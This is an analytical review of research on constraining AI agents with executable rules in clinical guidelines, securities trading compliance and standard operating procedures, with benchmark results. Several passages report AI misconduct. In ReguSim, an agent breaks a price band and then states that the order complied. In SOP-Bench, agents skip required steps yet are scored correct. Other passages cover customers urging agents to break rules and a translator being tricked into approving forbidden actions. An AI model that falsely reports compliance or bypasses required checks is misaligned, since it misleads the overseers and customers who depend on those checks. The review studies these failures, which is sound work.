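Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, test how much it matters whether code or a language model applies the guideline. In their system, MedDEx, a language model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed list of values. Ordinary code calculates whatever follows from those values and chooses the treatment pathway. The model then writes a plan within that pathway. The competing methods let the model choose the pathway, and some have several copies of the model discuss the case.

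Two of the tests were MEGA-CDP, in which the system must reach the conclusion that a guideline prescribes, and MedGUIDE, a set of multiple-choice questions. These are the scores with Qwen3-8B, a small open model:

| Test | Model alone | Best method in which the model applies the guideline | MedDEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEGA-CDP | 83.17% | 83.71% | 96.29% |
| MedGUIDE | 68.77% | 69.36% | 69.70% |

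Chen, Jiang and colleagues built MEGA-CDP by having a language model turn each guideline into a decision tree and then write a patient case for each path through the tree (*Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, 2026). MedDEx's code for this test comes from the same trees. The large gain on MEGA-CDP is good evidence that code follows a known tree more reliably than a small model does, but it doesn't show that the tree matches the guideline, which was the harder problem in the NICE conversion.

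On MedGUIDE, the rules often permit several answers and the model has to choose among them, which helps explain why MedDEx barely improves the score. However, MedDEx needs only two model calls per question, compared with about 20 for the discussion methods.

The third test, LungCURE, uses the records of 1,000 real lung cancer patients in Chinese and English. The system has to work out the cancer's stage, which has three parts: T for the tumour, N for the lymph nodes and M for spread to other parts of the body. Across three small models and two languages, MedDEx got all three parts right for 18% to 32% of patients. This was better than every competing method but far too low for a hospital to rely on.

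Errors in each part add up. With Qwen2.5-7B on the English records, MedDEx got T right for 52% of patients, N for 71% and M for 67%. It got all three right for 27%, close to the roughly 25% expected if the errors were independent.

A wrong cancer stage doesn't always lead to the wrong treatment. When Lu and colleagues removed the code that calculates the stage and had the model assign it instead, exact staging accuracy fell by 18.8 percentage points, but agreement with the doctors' treatment plans fell by only 1.3 points. The treatment pathway depends mostly on broader facts, such as whether the cancer has spread, so confusing two neighbouring tumour-size categories often doesn't change it.

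Other experiments separated reading the facts from applying the rules. The same pathway code did much worse with worse inputs. It chose the same pathway as the doctor's plan for 67.0% of patients when given the full set of structured values, but for 24.7% when given a free-text summary and the model's own guess at the stage. When the code and the small model received identical facts and the correct stage, the code matched 79.9% of the doctors' pathways. The model matched at most 59.5%, even with the guideline's rules in its prompt, and 58.3% when asked to reason step by step.

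Lu and colleagues let the model record some facts, such as tumour type, as unknown, but the version they tested still fills in default values for missing data. They don't report how that version would perform if it could decline to answer.

### Larger models

All of these models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters. Lu and colleagues used two much stronger models, GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to help write MedDEx's code, but didn't test how well either could apply a guideline. The advantage of code might shrink or disappear with such models.

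Chen and colleagues provide some evidence from larger models. They gave 16 models the full text of a guideline and compared two versions of the task. In one, the description of the patient's case contained everything the model needed. In the other, the model had to ask for the patient's details one question at a time.

| Model | Correct decisions with all facts supplied | Correct decisions when asking for facts |
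|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.9% | 26.7% |
| Average of all 16 | 65.4% | 24.9% |

These figures can't be compared with MedDEx's 96.29% because the two studies score answers differently. On the same 7,458 cases, Qwen3-8B alone gets 60.9% here and 83.17% in the MedDEx study. Within this table, GPT-5.4 was only two points ahead of Qwen3-8B when the facts were supplied, so model size helped less than one might expect.

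Every model scored lower when it had to ask for facts. Part of the drop came from conversations that never properly ended, which happened in about a quarter of GPT-5.4's cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished 99% of its conversations and still lost 30 points. The lower scores better reflect clinical use, where an agent usually has to find out what it needs to know. Neither version of the task tests whether a large model would do better with MedDEx's code.

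### Other ways to use a guideline

Three other designs differ in where they keep the guideline's logic, which affects how easily a hospital can inspect and update it.

| Design | Form of the guideline | What makes the decision | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedDEx | Program code | The code, using facts from the model | Change the code |
| CPGPrompt | Decision tree | A program that asks the model a question at each branch | Change the tree |
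| Large Language Expert | Structured English with logical rules | The rules, using facts from the model | Change the affected sentence and rule |
| MedGuideX | Training questions | The trained model | Probably train again |

In *CPGPrompt*, Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees, which they then checked by hand. To assess a patient, a program starts at the top of the tree and prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient has a sudden, severe headache. The program records every answer, so a doctor can see where an error began.

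On invented patient notes, the system found every patient who needed a referral, but a program that referred everybody would have done almost as well, because all 99 back pain patients and 91 of the 96 prostate patients needed one. Judging from the reported precision, the system also referred 21 or 22 of the 30 headache patients who didn't need a referral. GPT-4o had trouble with phrases such as "denies neurological deficits", and the questions didn't allow for "unknown". The system was worse at choosing the right kind of referral or treatment, with F1 scores of 0.44 for headache, 0.72 for back pain and 0.77 for prostate cancer.

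Color Health's Large Language Expert stores each recommendation in English alongside a logical rule that a doctor can review. Al-Dajani and colleagues used it to find which tests 100 patients with breast or colon cancer still needed before treatment. They ran it twice for each patient, once with the records available at diagnosis and once with those available just before treatment. A doctor changed 2.1% of the 12,532 facts the model extracted and 4.5% of the 2,971 entries about recommended tests.

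Those low rates depend on how carefully the doctor looked. Each breast cancer review contained about 89 facts and took the doctor a median of 5.2 minutes to check, or about 3.5 seconds per fact. At that speed, the doctor could hardly have compared every answer with the record. The doctor was also a company employee and saw the model's answers first, which makes it easier to accept a plausible mistake.

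The corrections are still useful because they show where the system fails. More than a third of the genuine errors in the facts involved dates, as when the model classed a 56-year-old as over 65. Ordinary code could calculate ages reliably. Other changes reflected clinical judgement. The system recommended a whole-body scan for one patient because it treated the patient's kidney failure and enlarged heart as signs that the cancer had spread to other organs. The doctor removed the recommendation because the cancer hadn't caused either problem.

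Shen and colleagues use executable rules only to create training material. They turned guidelines into 2,793 small programs and ran them on invented patients to produce questions with known answers. Some questions are about how the recommendation should change when one fact about the patient changes. They then trained a nine-billion-parameter model on these questions.

The share of correct recommendations rose from 58.7% to 68.3% on guidelines kept out of the training. When a changed fact should have altered the recommendation, the trained model got both versions of the case right 51% of the time, up from 35%. Another language model supplied the reference answers, so doctors might disagree with some of them. The trained model also has no separate rule for a hospital to inspect or a monitor to run, so this training can improve an agent's decisions but doesn't provide a way to check them.

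### Patients with several conditions

Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have more than one. So a rule that accurately translates one guideline can still produce dangerous advice for a patient whom another guideline also covers.

Xie and Du looked for conflicting recommendations in 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, a group of drugs for diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. They wrote each recommendation as a condition and an action. Two recommendations conflict if a solver can find a patient who meets both conditions, and one action allows a drug that the other forbids. They also counted some milder disagreements, such as "avoid" in one recommendation and "contraindicated" in another.

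| How the two groups of patients relate | Pairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They partly overlap | 2,442 | Give the drug for diabetes with kidney disease; don't give it to patients with symptoms of low blood pressure |
| One lies inside the other | 115 | Avoid metformin below an eGFR of 45; never give it below 30 |
| They are the same | 37 | Continue the drug in patients on dialysis; stop the drug in patients on dialysis |

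The 2,442 partial overlaps make up 94% of the pairs in this table, although the paper's abstract gives 90.6%. They aren't necessarily disagreements between specialists. A doctor would usually read the warning about low blood pressure as an exception to the advice on kidney disease, even though the kidney guideline doesn't mention it, but somebody has to write that exception into a program. In the 37 direct contradictions, no reading satisfies both guidelines, so a doctor or hospital has to choose one.

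The solver can find these conflicts only if the rules are correct. In a check of 565 machine-written rules, 80.1% were correct. The most common error was lost context. For example, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" became a rule for all patients, much as the HIPAA marketing clause lost its qualifiers. A rule that applies too broadly can create false conflicts. Xie and Du corrected the errors by hand before counting the pairs in the table.

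Without those corrections, their automatic pipeline scored an F1 of 0.861 at finding conflicts, against 0.298 for GPT-5 reading the recommendations directly. The test favoured the pipeline because the pairs came from its own output, which experts then checked, so any conflict it missed probably wouldn't be in the test.

The method also can't detect a treatment that one guideline leaves out. For heart failure, the cardiology guidelines recommend four types of drug, including beta-blockers. The kidney guidelines recommend three and don't require beta-blockers. Neither forbids what the other recommends, so the solver finds no conflict. But an agent that followed only the kidney guidelines could leave out the beta-blocker for a patient who has both diseases.

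When sources conflict, the Large Language Expert can either follow a ranking set by the hospital, which may place its own policy above a national guideline, or show the conflict to a doctor. Ranking works well when two sources disagree about the same patients, but less well for a patient with both failing kidneys and low blood pressure, because neither the kidney guideline nor the blood pressure warning should always take priority. The right choice depends on how severe each problem is, and a program can make it only if somebody has written down how to weigh them.

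## Which financial rules can be checked before an agent acts?

A program can check many financial rules without using judgment. If an exchange forbids trades more than 10% above the previous day's closing price and a share closed at $50, a program can reject any order to trade it above $55. Other rules depend on why someone traded or what they did next. Spoofing, for example, means placing large orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about demand. The first of these orders looks the same as an honest one when it arrives.

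| Rule | What a program needs to know | When it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Price band | The order's price and the previous close | Before the order |
| Credit limit | The customer's limit and open orders | Before the order |
| Trading halt | Which shares the exchange has halted | Before the order |
| Ban on same-day resale | How many shares the customer bought today | Before the order |
| Ban on wash trading (trading with oneself to fake activity) | Who controls the accounts on both sides | Sometimes before, often only after |
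| Ban on spoofing | Later cancellations and the trader's intention | After the order |

### A legal duty to check orders first

US law requires some of these checks. In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. It applies to broker-dealers (firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves) with direct access to an exchange or similar market. Before the rule, some of these firms let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the firm's identifier without checking the orders first.

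The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, it sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The broker is responsible for all trading under its identifier, so its duty to check orders also covers those from an AI agent.

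The rule's text, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to do several things, including:

- reject orders that would exceed a pre-set credit or capital threshold;
- reject orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates;
- prevent orders that break a requirement that applies before entry, such as a trading halt;
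- prevent orders for securities that the customer or broker may not trade.

The rule contains no dollar amounts. Each broker chooses its own thresholds, partly from the customer's finances and trading patterns, so a constraint translated from the text alone would be missing those values.

One kind of limit can't replace another. Suppose someone wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so either both pass a credit limit or both fail it, but comparing the entered price with the current market price exposes the mistake.

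Even a credit limit can depend on an estimate. Suppose a customer with a $1 million limit has $900,000 in unexecuted orders and sends another for $200,000. If every order counts in full, the total is $1.1 million and the broker must reject the new one. But with some trading strategies, predictably few orders execute, so the SEC lets brokers discount unexecuted orders based on how likely they are to execute, provided that brokers keep checking the accuracy of their estimates. If the broker counts the $900,000 at 50%, the total is $650,000 and the new order passes.

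The SEC requires that surveillance staff receive reports of executed trades immediately, but it doesn't require them to search those reports for manipulation or fraud right away.

### A proof for every order

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes going beyond ordinary limits by proving that each of an agent's actions complies. It uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks mathematical proofs. A compliance officer writes a policy in English, and Aristotle, an AI system for proving theorems, translates it into Lean. When an agent tries to trade, another program intercepts the request, adds current facts such as the firm's available capital, and turns "this trade satisfies the policy" into a statement to prove. The trade goes ahead only if the kernel accepts a proof.

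One of Rashie's example policies forbids trades that exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. A natural translation is:

v ≤ 0.1 × C

Here v is the value of the trade and C is the firm's capital at the start of the day. If C is $10 million, an agent can make nine trades of $1 million each, all with valid proofs, and commit 90% of the capital. If the officer meant to limit the day's total, the translation contains an error that the kernel can't detect, because every proof starts from the formula.

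Rashie acknowledges that translation is the weak point. If an attacker tricked Aristotle into mapping a forbidden action to a permitted symbol, the kernel would approve the action. The paper reports no experiments. It leaves measuring translation accuracy to a future trial in which the system would only observe, and staff would compare its verdicts with human reviews. The promised speed of about five microseconds per check comes from Amazon's tests of its Cedar language. Those tests measured how fast a Lean model evaluates access requests, a different task from proving that a trade satisfies a financial policy.

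### Does the rule demand certainty?

Rashie argues that a language model can't serve as the filter Rule 15c3-5 requires. Even if it blocked 99.9% of forbidden orders, the firm couldn't guarantee compliance and would therefore lack the "exclusive control" the rule demands.

The SEC's rule puts the controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The phrase refers to who runs the controls, because the SEC wanted to stop brokers from relying on customers to police themselves. A broker may use another company's software, as long as that company is independent of the customer and only the broker can adjust the controls.

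The rule requires only that controls be "reasonably designed", not that they provide absolute certainty, and the SEC explains that suitable controls vary with a broker's business and customers. Brokers may discount open orders, so a compulsory check can include an estimate of probability. Rashie also describes the rule as a response to failures including Knight Capital's $440 million loss in 2012, but the SEC adopted it in 2010.

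A language model could still be a poor choice for this job. Ordinary code can compare an order with a limit exactly and with very little computation, so a firm that used a model for the comparison would struggle to show that its design was reasonable. A filter that blocked 99.9% of the 120,000 orders in the SEC's example would let through about 120, worth $720,000 in total. That estimate assumes independent errors, but the orders are nearly identical, so a filter that misjudged one might misjudge thousands.

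None of this requires Lean, but proofs could be more useful for checking a firm's policies together, for instance to show that no combination of them lets an order exceed the limit. Firms would also need a way to change Rashie's "immutable" policies, because the SEC expects brokers to adjust thresholds promptly when they are no longer appropriate.

### Three models build a shared vocabulary

A firm can write a few limits by hand, but an exchange's rulebook may contain hundreds of rules. Xue, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Explicating Tacit Regulatory Knowledge from LLMs to Auto-Formalize Requirements*, describe RAFT, which translates such rules and generates test cases for trading software. Three language models, GPT-5, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, read regulations and existing test cases and build three things:

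1. **A vocabulary.** Each model proposes elements such as "Quantity" and "Price". RAFT keeps those that at least two models propose and groups the rarer ones as "Others". The financial vocabulary has 14 core elements.
2. **A syntax.** Every rule has an IF part and a THEN part, made of comparisons between an element and a value, which "and", "or" and "not" can join.
3. **Tests of testability.** A rule must be complete, use definite values, describe an action that software can execute, have an observable result and not conflict with another rule.

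RAFT keeps everything any model proposes for the syntax and for the criteria that decide whether a rule is testable, to avoid losing regulatory logic. But one model's mistaken criterion could exclude good rules. Xue and colleagues call the combined result tacit knowledge, although the models could also draw on written rules and test cases.

A model then translates each rule, and a syntax checker sends back any malformed translation. On 19 financial documents, the translations had a token-level F1 of 89.0%. This score measures how many words and symbols they share with versions based on experts' feedback. RAFT could automate 77.6% of the requirements, and fewer than 5% needed manual work. The rest, at least 17%, may be descriptive passages that contain no duty to test.

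Finally, RAFT generates test cases, including values on either side of a limit. Xue and colleagues compared them with test cases that financial institutions use for the rules of six exchanges. In the table, scenario coverage measures how many of the rules' business situations are tested. LLM4Fin is an earlier system.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Scenario coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 92.4% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 87.3% |
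| RAFT | 90.6% | 93.2% | 91.7% | 86.5% |
| LLM4Fin | 68.6% | 71.9% | 68.1% | 73.2% |
| Language models prompted directly | 16.4% | 38.1% | 21.9% | 35.5% |

RAFT's F1 ranged from 84.7% for Nasdaq's options rules to 96.4% for Shenzhen's bond rules. RAFT took 2.5 hours, including expert review, while the human testers took 5.7 hours. Leaving out the testability checks cut precision by about a third, because RAFT then generated cases for untestable rules. RAFT also did well outside finance, with an F1 of 92.7% for traffic rules and 94.3% for power-grid standards.

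These scores measure agreement with existing tests. Xue and colleagues had no access to the institutions' software, so they couldn't count how many faults RAFT's tests would find. RAFT also used existing test cases to build its vocabulary, which would inflate the scores if any of those cases were also among the tests used for scoring.

### When is a trade a block?

One of RAFT's examples is a New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) rule on block trades, which are unusually large trades. A block is at least 10,000 shares, or a quantity of stock with a market value of at least $200,000. With shorter names, the condition in RAFT's printed translation is:

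block trade AND security AND Quantity ≥ 10,000 OR Price ≥ $200,000

Suppose an agent trades 2,500 shares at $100 each. The trade is worth $250,000, so it is a block. The translation may or may not classify it as one, depending on whether "Price" means the price of one share or of the whole order. RAFT lists "Price" as an element of a trading operation but doesn't specify which meaning applies.

| Trade | Market value | Block under the rule? | If "Price" is per share | If "Price" is the total |
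|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 shares at $5 | $50,000 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2,500 shares at $100 | $250,000 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1,500 shares at $100 | $150,000 | No | No | No |

The translation is therefore not necessarily wrong about value, but it is unsafe to hand to a programmer. Share orders normally state a price per share, and a program that read "Price" from that field would miss the second trade. An unambiguous condition would be:

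Quantity ≥ 10,000 ∨ (Quantity × price per share) ≥ $200,000

RAFT's syntax can't express this because each comparison only compares one element with a fixed value and can't multiply two elements. The vocabulary would need a separate element for market value, which it lacks.

The mix of AND and OR is a clearer fault. Most programming languages apply AND before OR, which would make the last condition sufficient alone. If "Price" means the total, any order worth $250,000 would satisfy the formula, even one that nobody submitted as a block trade. RAFT's printed grammar doesn't specify which operator applies first, and its prompt requires brackets where "or" makes them necessary. The printed example also breaks the grammar by putting the action before the preconditions, so it may be a simplified illustration rather than the software's exact output.

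These problems would barely lower a token-level score. The printed rule has 30 words and symbols. A version with brackets and "MarketValue" in place of "Price" would have 32, of which 29 would match the printed rule. The F1 would be 2 × 29 / (30 + 32), or 93.5%, which is higher than RAFT's average.

A check that uses the right formula can still fail if it is applied to the wrong orders. NYSE Regulation's *Rule 72(d)* (2014) reminds brokers on the trading floor that they can't combine orders to reach the block size for certain trades. Two orders for 1,500 shares each at $100 total $300,000, but neither qualifies. A monitor that checked only the combined order would accept it.

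### Trading hours in another paragraph

RAFT's other NYSE example is a rule that lets a type of bond order execute only in the "Core Bond Trading Session". RAFT classifies the rule as untestable because the name of the session isn't a definite time. The hours are in a separate paragraph, Rule 86(i). According to a notice on Justia (2016), the session runs from 8:00 a.m. to 5:00 p.m. Eastern Time.

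Once a program has looked up the hours, it can check this rule as easily as a price band. RAFT's prompt requires each rule to be verifiable without any other text, so the 77.6% probably understates the share of requirements a program could check if it had the definitions.

Copying the hours into the constraint would make it testable, but the constraint could become wrong if the hours change. A Federal Register notice (2014) contains NYSE's proposal to start the session at 8:00 a.m. instead of 9:30. After such a change, a constraint with the old time would reject a valid trade at 8:30. Keeping the hours in one dated table that every rule refers to would be safer.

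### How agents trade under executable rules

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ReguSim*, tested how often agents attempt trades that break such rules. Each agent starts with $100,000 and makes 30 decisions over ten simulated days. A program checks every order and refuses to execute any that breaks a rule. There are five sets of rules, three of them loosely based on American, Chinese and Hong Kong markets. The Chinese version has a 10% price band and forbids selling shares on the day of purchase, which the program checks with this condition:

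q ≤ max(L − B, 0)

Here q is the number of shares the agent wants to sell, L is the number it holds and B is the number it bought that day.

In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro held 900 shares when the price rose 15.4%, from $102.30 to $118.10. It noted that this was far outside the 10% band, which capped the price at $112.53, but it ordered the sale of all 900 shares anyway and stated that the order complied. The order also broke a second rule, because the agent had bought 100 of the shares that day and could sell only 800. The prompt didn't include that fact, so only the price violation was the agent's mistake.

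Luo and colleagues then ran newer models. A session with no orders counts as having no rejections, which makes an inactive agent look compliant. To correct for this, the fourth column shows the rejection rate divided by the share of sessions with at least one order.

| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions with no orders | Rejected, in sessions with orders | Decisions that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
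| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.5% | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 11.5% | 10.7% | 12.9% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 22.8% | 26.2% |

Astra has the lowest rejection rate only because it often didn't trade. When prompted to trade aggressively, all three models placed orders in every session, and their rejection rates were 14.6% for Astra, 13.7% for Fable and 28.8% for Kimi. When prompted to be conservative, Astra placed no orders in 85% of sessions, and its rejection rate was 3.2%. That works out at about 21% in the sessions where it did trade, though there were only about 11 of them.

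Agents told only to maximize profit had more orders rejected than agents given a neutral goal (14.1% versus 6.9% for Astra, and 13.6% versus 7.2% for Fable). The two groups faced different simulated prices, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference. Prices also jumped by about 15% twice in every session to trigger the price bands, so these rates don't predict how often an agent would break the rules in a normal market.

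### A language model as the checker

Luo and colleagues also tested the kind of filter that Rashie warns about. They gave four models the rules and the exact state of the account, then asked whether each order should go through, using 128 orders that the program had rejected and 128 that it had accepted. The models approved between 6% and 20% of the rejected orders, far more than Rashie's hypothetical 0.1%.

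Fable approved more of the 128 orders that should have been rejected when the prompt included the trader's explanation. It approved eight without the explanation and 19 with it, but only two when the prompt also included an instruction to check cash, holdings and limits one by one. The explanation had no clear effect on the other models. All the wrongly approved orders broke limits on cash, holdings or borrowing, and none broke the price band or the resale rule. Checking those limits takes some arithmetic, which code can do without using the explanation.

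### Recognizing manipulation afterwards

ReguBench, the companion test, covers rules that depend on a pattern of trading. It has 900 marked orders from artificial trading records, and half are examples of manipulation, spread across five kinds that include spoofing and wash trading. A detector is given each order with up to four records before it and four after it. A check before the trade would have none of the later records, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a program could block manipulation in advance.

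| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 90.4% | 90.4% | 89.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 91.7% | 70.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.1% | 75.3% | 70.0% |
| Hand-written rules | 79.7% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.6% | 76.7% | 62.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.6% | 70.9% | 60.6% |

Luo and colleagues obtained these results with neutral account labels. The language models' F1 scores were 8 to 18 points higher with the original names, which hinted at each account's role. Pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders push up a price and then sell, were especially hard. Astra scored 36.6% on them, compared with 80.6% on spoofing.

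Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, did best using 17 numbers calculated from the same records. However, it had trained on 900 labelled orders from the same generator, while the language models were given no examples. It scored 100% on "marking the close" (trading near the end of a period to move the final price), even though the records don't show when the period ends. It had probably learned other patterns in the generated data that wouldn't appear in real manipulation.

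Manipulation is also much rarer in practice than in a test where it makes up half the cases. The logistic regression results imply that the model wrongly flags roughly 10% of innocent orders. If one order in 1,000 were manipulative, then out of 10,000 orders the model would catch nine of the ten manipulative ones and flag about 960 innocent ones. The real number might be lower, because the innocent orders in ReguBench often sit next to manipulative ones and are harder to clear. Staff could review the flagged trades afterwards, but a broker that blocked them in advance would refuse almost a tenth of its customers' legitimate orders.

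## Can agents be held to standard operating procedures?

An exchange's rulebook limits which orders a broker may send, but leaves the broker to decide how to prepare them. A standard operating procedure (SOP) also covers the preparation. It puts steps in order, assumes particular tools, such as a customer database or an approval form, and is written for trained staff. Unlike a statute, an SOP can be rewritten by the company that uses it, and the company can ask the person who wrote it what a step means.

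### Steps as preconditions

Suppose a shop has this procedure for refunds:

1. Verify the customer's identity.
2. Look up the order.
3. If the refund is over $100, get a supervisor's approval.
4. Issue the refund.

An agent has one tool for each step. To make the procedure checkable, the shop can attach a precondition to a tool, which is a condition that must be true before the agent may call it:

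- Look up the order: I
- Issue the refund: I ∧ L ∧ (a ≤ 100 ∨ S)

I means the customer has passed verification, L means the agent has looked up this order, a is the amount in dollars, and S means a supervisor has approved this refund at this amount. The "and" makes I and L prerequisites for every refund, and the "or" expresses the branch. On its own, the refund's precondition would accept the two prerequisites in either order. The lookup's precondition enforces "in this order" by requiring verification first, so the agent can't open a stranger's order before checking who is asking.

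| Agent's calls | Result |
|---|---|
| Verify, look up, refund $60 | The program allows every call |
| Look up, verify, refund $60 | It refuses the lookup |
| Verify, look up, refund $140 | It refuses the refund |
| Verify, look up, get approval for $140, refund $140 | It allows every call |
| Verify, look up, get approval for $140, refund $240 | It refuses the refund, because S covers only $140 |

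These preconditions let the agent ask for approval before it looks up the order, although the list puts the lookup first. If the supervisor uses the order's details to decide, the shop needs another precondition that requires the lookup before the request. Otherwise, adding one would block a harmless variation. A numbered list puts every step in sequence without showing which parts of the sequence matter.

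### SOPBench and the requests an agent should refuse

SOPBench tests whether agents respect preconditions like these. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark, then also called AgentOrca, with 663 tasks in five domains: a bank, a department of motor vehicles, a healthcare provider, a library and an online market. The current version adds hotels and universities. *Compile, Then Page* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used 830 tasks from the seven domains.

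Each domain has service functions, which do what the customer wants, and verification functions, which check a condition. Li and colleagues wrote the conditions for every service function twice, in English for the agent and in code for the grader. To schedule a driving test, for example, the customer must be at least 16 *and* have passed the knowledge test. To prove their identity, customers can give a password *or* a social security number. To renew vehicle insurance, the agent must check that the customer has a registered vehicle and *then* that the vehicle is insured. Li and colleagues made test cases by setting different conditions to true or false, so the agent should refuse some requests.

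A program then applies three checks, and a run must pass all of them:

- The conditions for every service function that the agent called were true at that moment.
- The final database matches the one that results when code enforces the conditions.
- The agent called the required verification functions before each service function.

The last check catches agents that get the right result by luck. An agent that transfers money without checking the balance passes the other two if the account happens to hold enough.

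In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks and Llama 3.1 70B passed 31.1%. Models did worse when conditions were more complex or the customer urged them to ignore a rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell as low as 25% in healthcare. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, passed 91.5% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones it was tested on.

Yu, Yin and colleagues looked at how the form of the procedure affects the result. They compiled SOPBench's coded conditions into pseudo-code that pairs each condition with the tool that checks it and ends in a refusal if the condition fails. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a low-cost model, then handled 125 bank requests in three ways:

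| Bank requests | Official English text | Whole program in the prompt | Program shown one part at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 to carry out | 74.4% | 71.8% | 76.9% |
| 86 to refuse | 68.6% | 93.0% | 100% |
| All 125 | 70.4% | 86.4% | 92.8% |

Nearly all the improvement is in refusals. Even with the best method, the agent failed on nine of the 39 requests it should have carried out. The researchers had also excluded another nine requests of this kind that no earlier model had passed, some because of confirmed faults in the simulator. Counting the excluded requests as failures lowers the pass rate from 92.8% to 86.6%.

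The compiler started from code that was already correct, so these results don't include errors from translating an English procedure into code. The official English also lacks some of the code's structure, such as the order in which to try alternatives. Adding the missing instructions on how to check each condition raised the English version's score from 70.4% to 76.8%, a difference that could be chance, so their absence explains only part of the gap. Laying out the same English like a program raised the score to 84.8%.

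Weaker models did worse when shown the program one part at a time. GPT-4o-mini fell from 75.2% with the whole program to 48.8%, partly because it kept running checks after it had already done what the customer wanted. In 19 of its 64 failures, the final database was right and the agent had violated no condition, so it failed only on the sequence of calls.

### SOP-Bench and right answers without the work

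Amazon's SOP-Bench, a separate benchmark, also dates from 2025. The version in Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2026), *SOP-Bench*, has 2,411 tasks in 12 business domains, including patient intake, dangerous goods and aircraft inspection. Experts wrote the procedures. A language model then refined them and generated tools and data, which the experts checked.

The benchmark has three measures. Suppose an agent reports finishing 90 of 100 tasks, and 72 of its answers are right. Its execution completion rate is 90/100, or 90%. Its conditional success rate is 72/90, or 80%, and its task success rate is 72/100, or 72%. These measures cover whether the agent finishes and what it answers, but not whether it followed the steps.

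Nandi and colleagues stress that newer models did not always do better. With ReAct, an agent design that alternates reasoning with tool calls, Claude 4 Opus succeeded on 72.4% of tasks and the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 63.3%, but Opus is the larger model. Between models of the same size, success fell from 72.4% to 68.3% for Opus and from 68.7% to 63.3% for Sonnet. With a simpler design that only calls tools, Opus fell by 1.5 points and Sonnet by 0.3, so the finding depends heavily on the software around the model.

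Some of the scores are also unreliable. Schabert and Peters (2026) found in *One Step at a Time* that a barcode-checking tool in the warehouse procedure reports a match based on whether the purchase order number is odd or even. An agent that follows the procedure gets 41% of these tasks wrong. If the same fault affected Nandi and colleagues' runs, their best warehouse score, 69%, is higher than the 59% such an agent could get.

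*MENTOR* (2026) reports that in the patient intake procedure, agents often looked up a patient's details and then registered the patient with different ones. These runs count as successes because the simulated registration tool returns the correct output whatever the agent enters, and the scorer doesn't check what was entered. Patient intake is the only procedure on which Nandi and colleagues report a score of 100%.

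Schabert and Peters measured how often agents skip the procedure and still answer correctly. They ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models and counted a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. With the whole procedure in the prompt, 2.1–4.5% of all trials ended in a right answer without meeting even that standard. In "know your business" tasks, which involve verifying companies, such runs produced 31–49% of the right answers. A bank can't rely on those answers, because the checks are meant to catch companies that look legitimate but aren't.

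τ-bench, an older test in which agents serve simulated customers, has a similar limitation. As *CXBench* (2026) notes, an agent can reach the correct outcome and still break the policy, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. *MANTRA* (2026) checked the steps themselves. It ran six models five times each on 285 tasks, some in domains from τ-bench, and none reached a very high rate of compliance. The τ-bench domains seemed harder for every model, although their manuals are shorter and they have fewer tools, apparently because the tools are more complex. Of all failed checks, 76% involved a call that the agent never made.

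### Prompt, graph or outside check

The simplest way to use a procedure is to put it in the agent's prompt, but how well this works depends heavily on the wording. Schabert and Peters rewrote the SOP-Bench procedures with words such as MUST and MAY, which internet standards use to separate requirements from options. Those words alone barely helped. When the rewritten text also specified the thresholds, the unusual cases and the exact tool for each step, DeepSeek V3.2's success rate rose from 61% to 83%. But the clearer text also made the answer easier to guess, and the share of right answers that came from runs that skipped the procedure rose from 0.3% to 5.1%.

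A second approach restricts what the agent can do next. *SOP-AGENT* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2025) stores the procedure as a graph of actions connected by conditions. At each point, a program shows the model the actions that can follow and offers only the tools for those actions. In the refund example, the agent would have two tools after the lookup, one to issue the refund and one to ask for approval.

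The model still decides which branch applies, because SOP-Agent usually infers which condition is true from the tool the model picks. If the model picks "issue the refund" for $140, the program takes the branch for small refunds. The filter also limits which tools the agent can call, but not necessarily how the agent uses them. In a text game about household tasks, the procedure for examining an object under a lamp called for picking up the object, but the agent tended to pick up the lamp.

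With GPT-4, SOP-Agent succeeded in 88.8% of these games, compared with 84.3% for a ReAct agent without the graph. SOP-Agent scored 99.8% on a customer-service test, but Ye and colleagues had built that test themselves and refined the procedures to make the agent more reliable.

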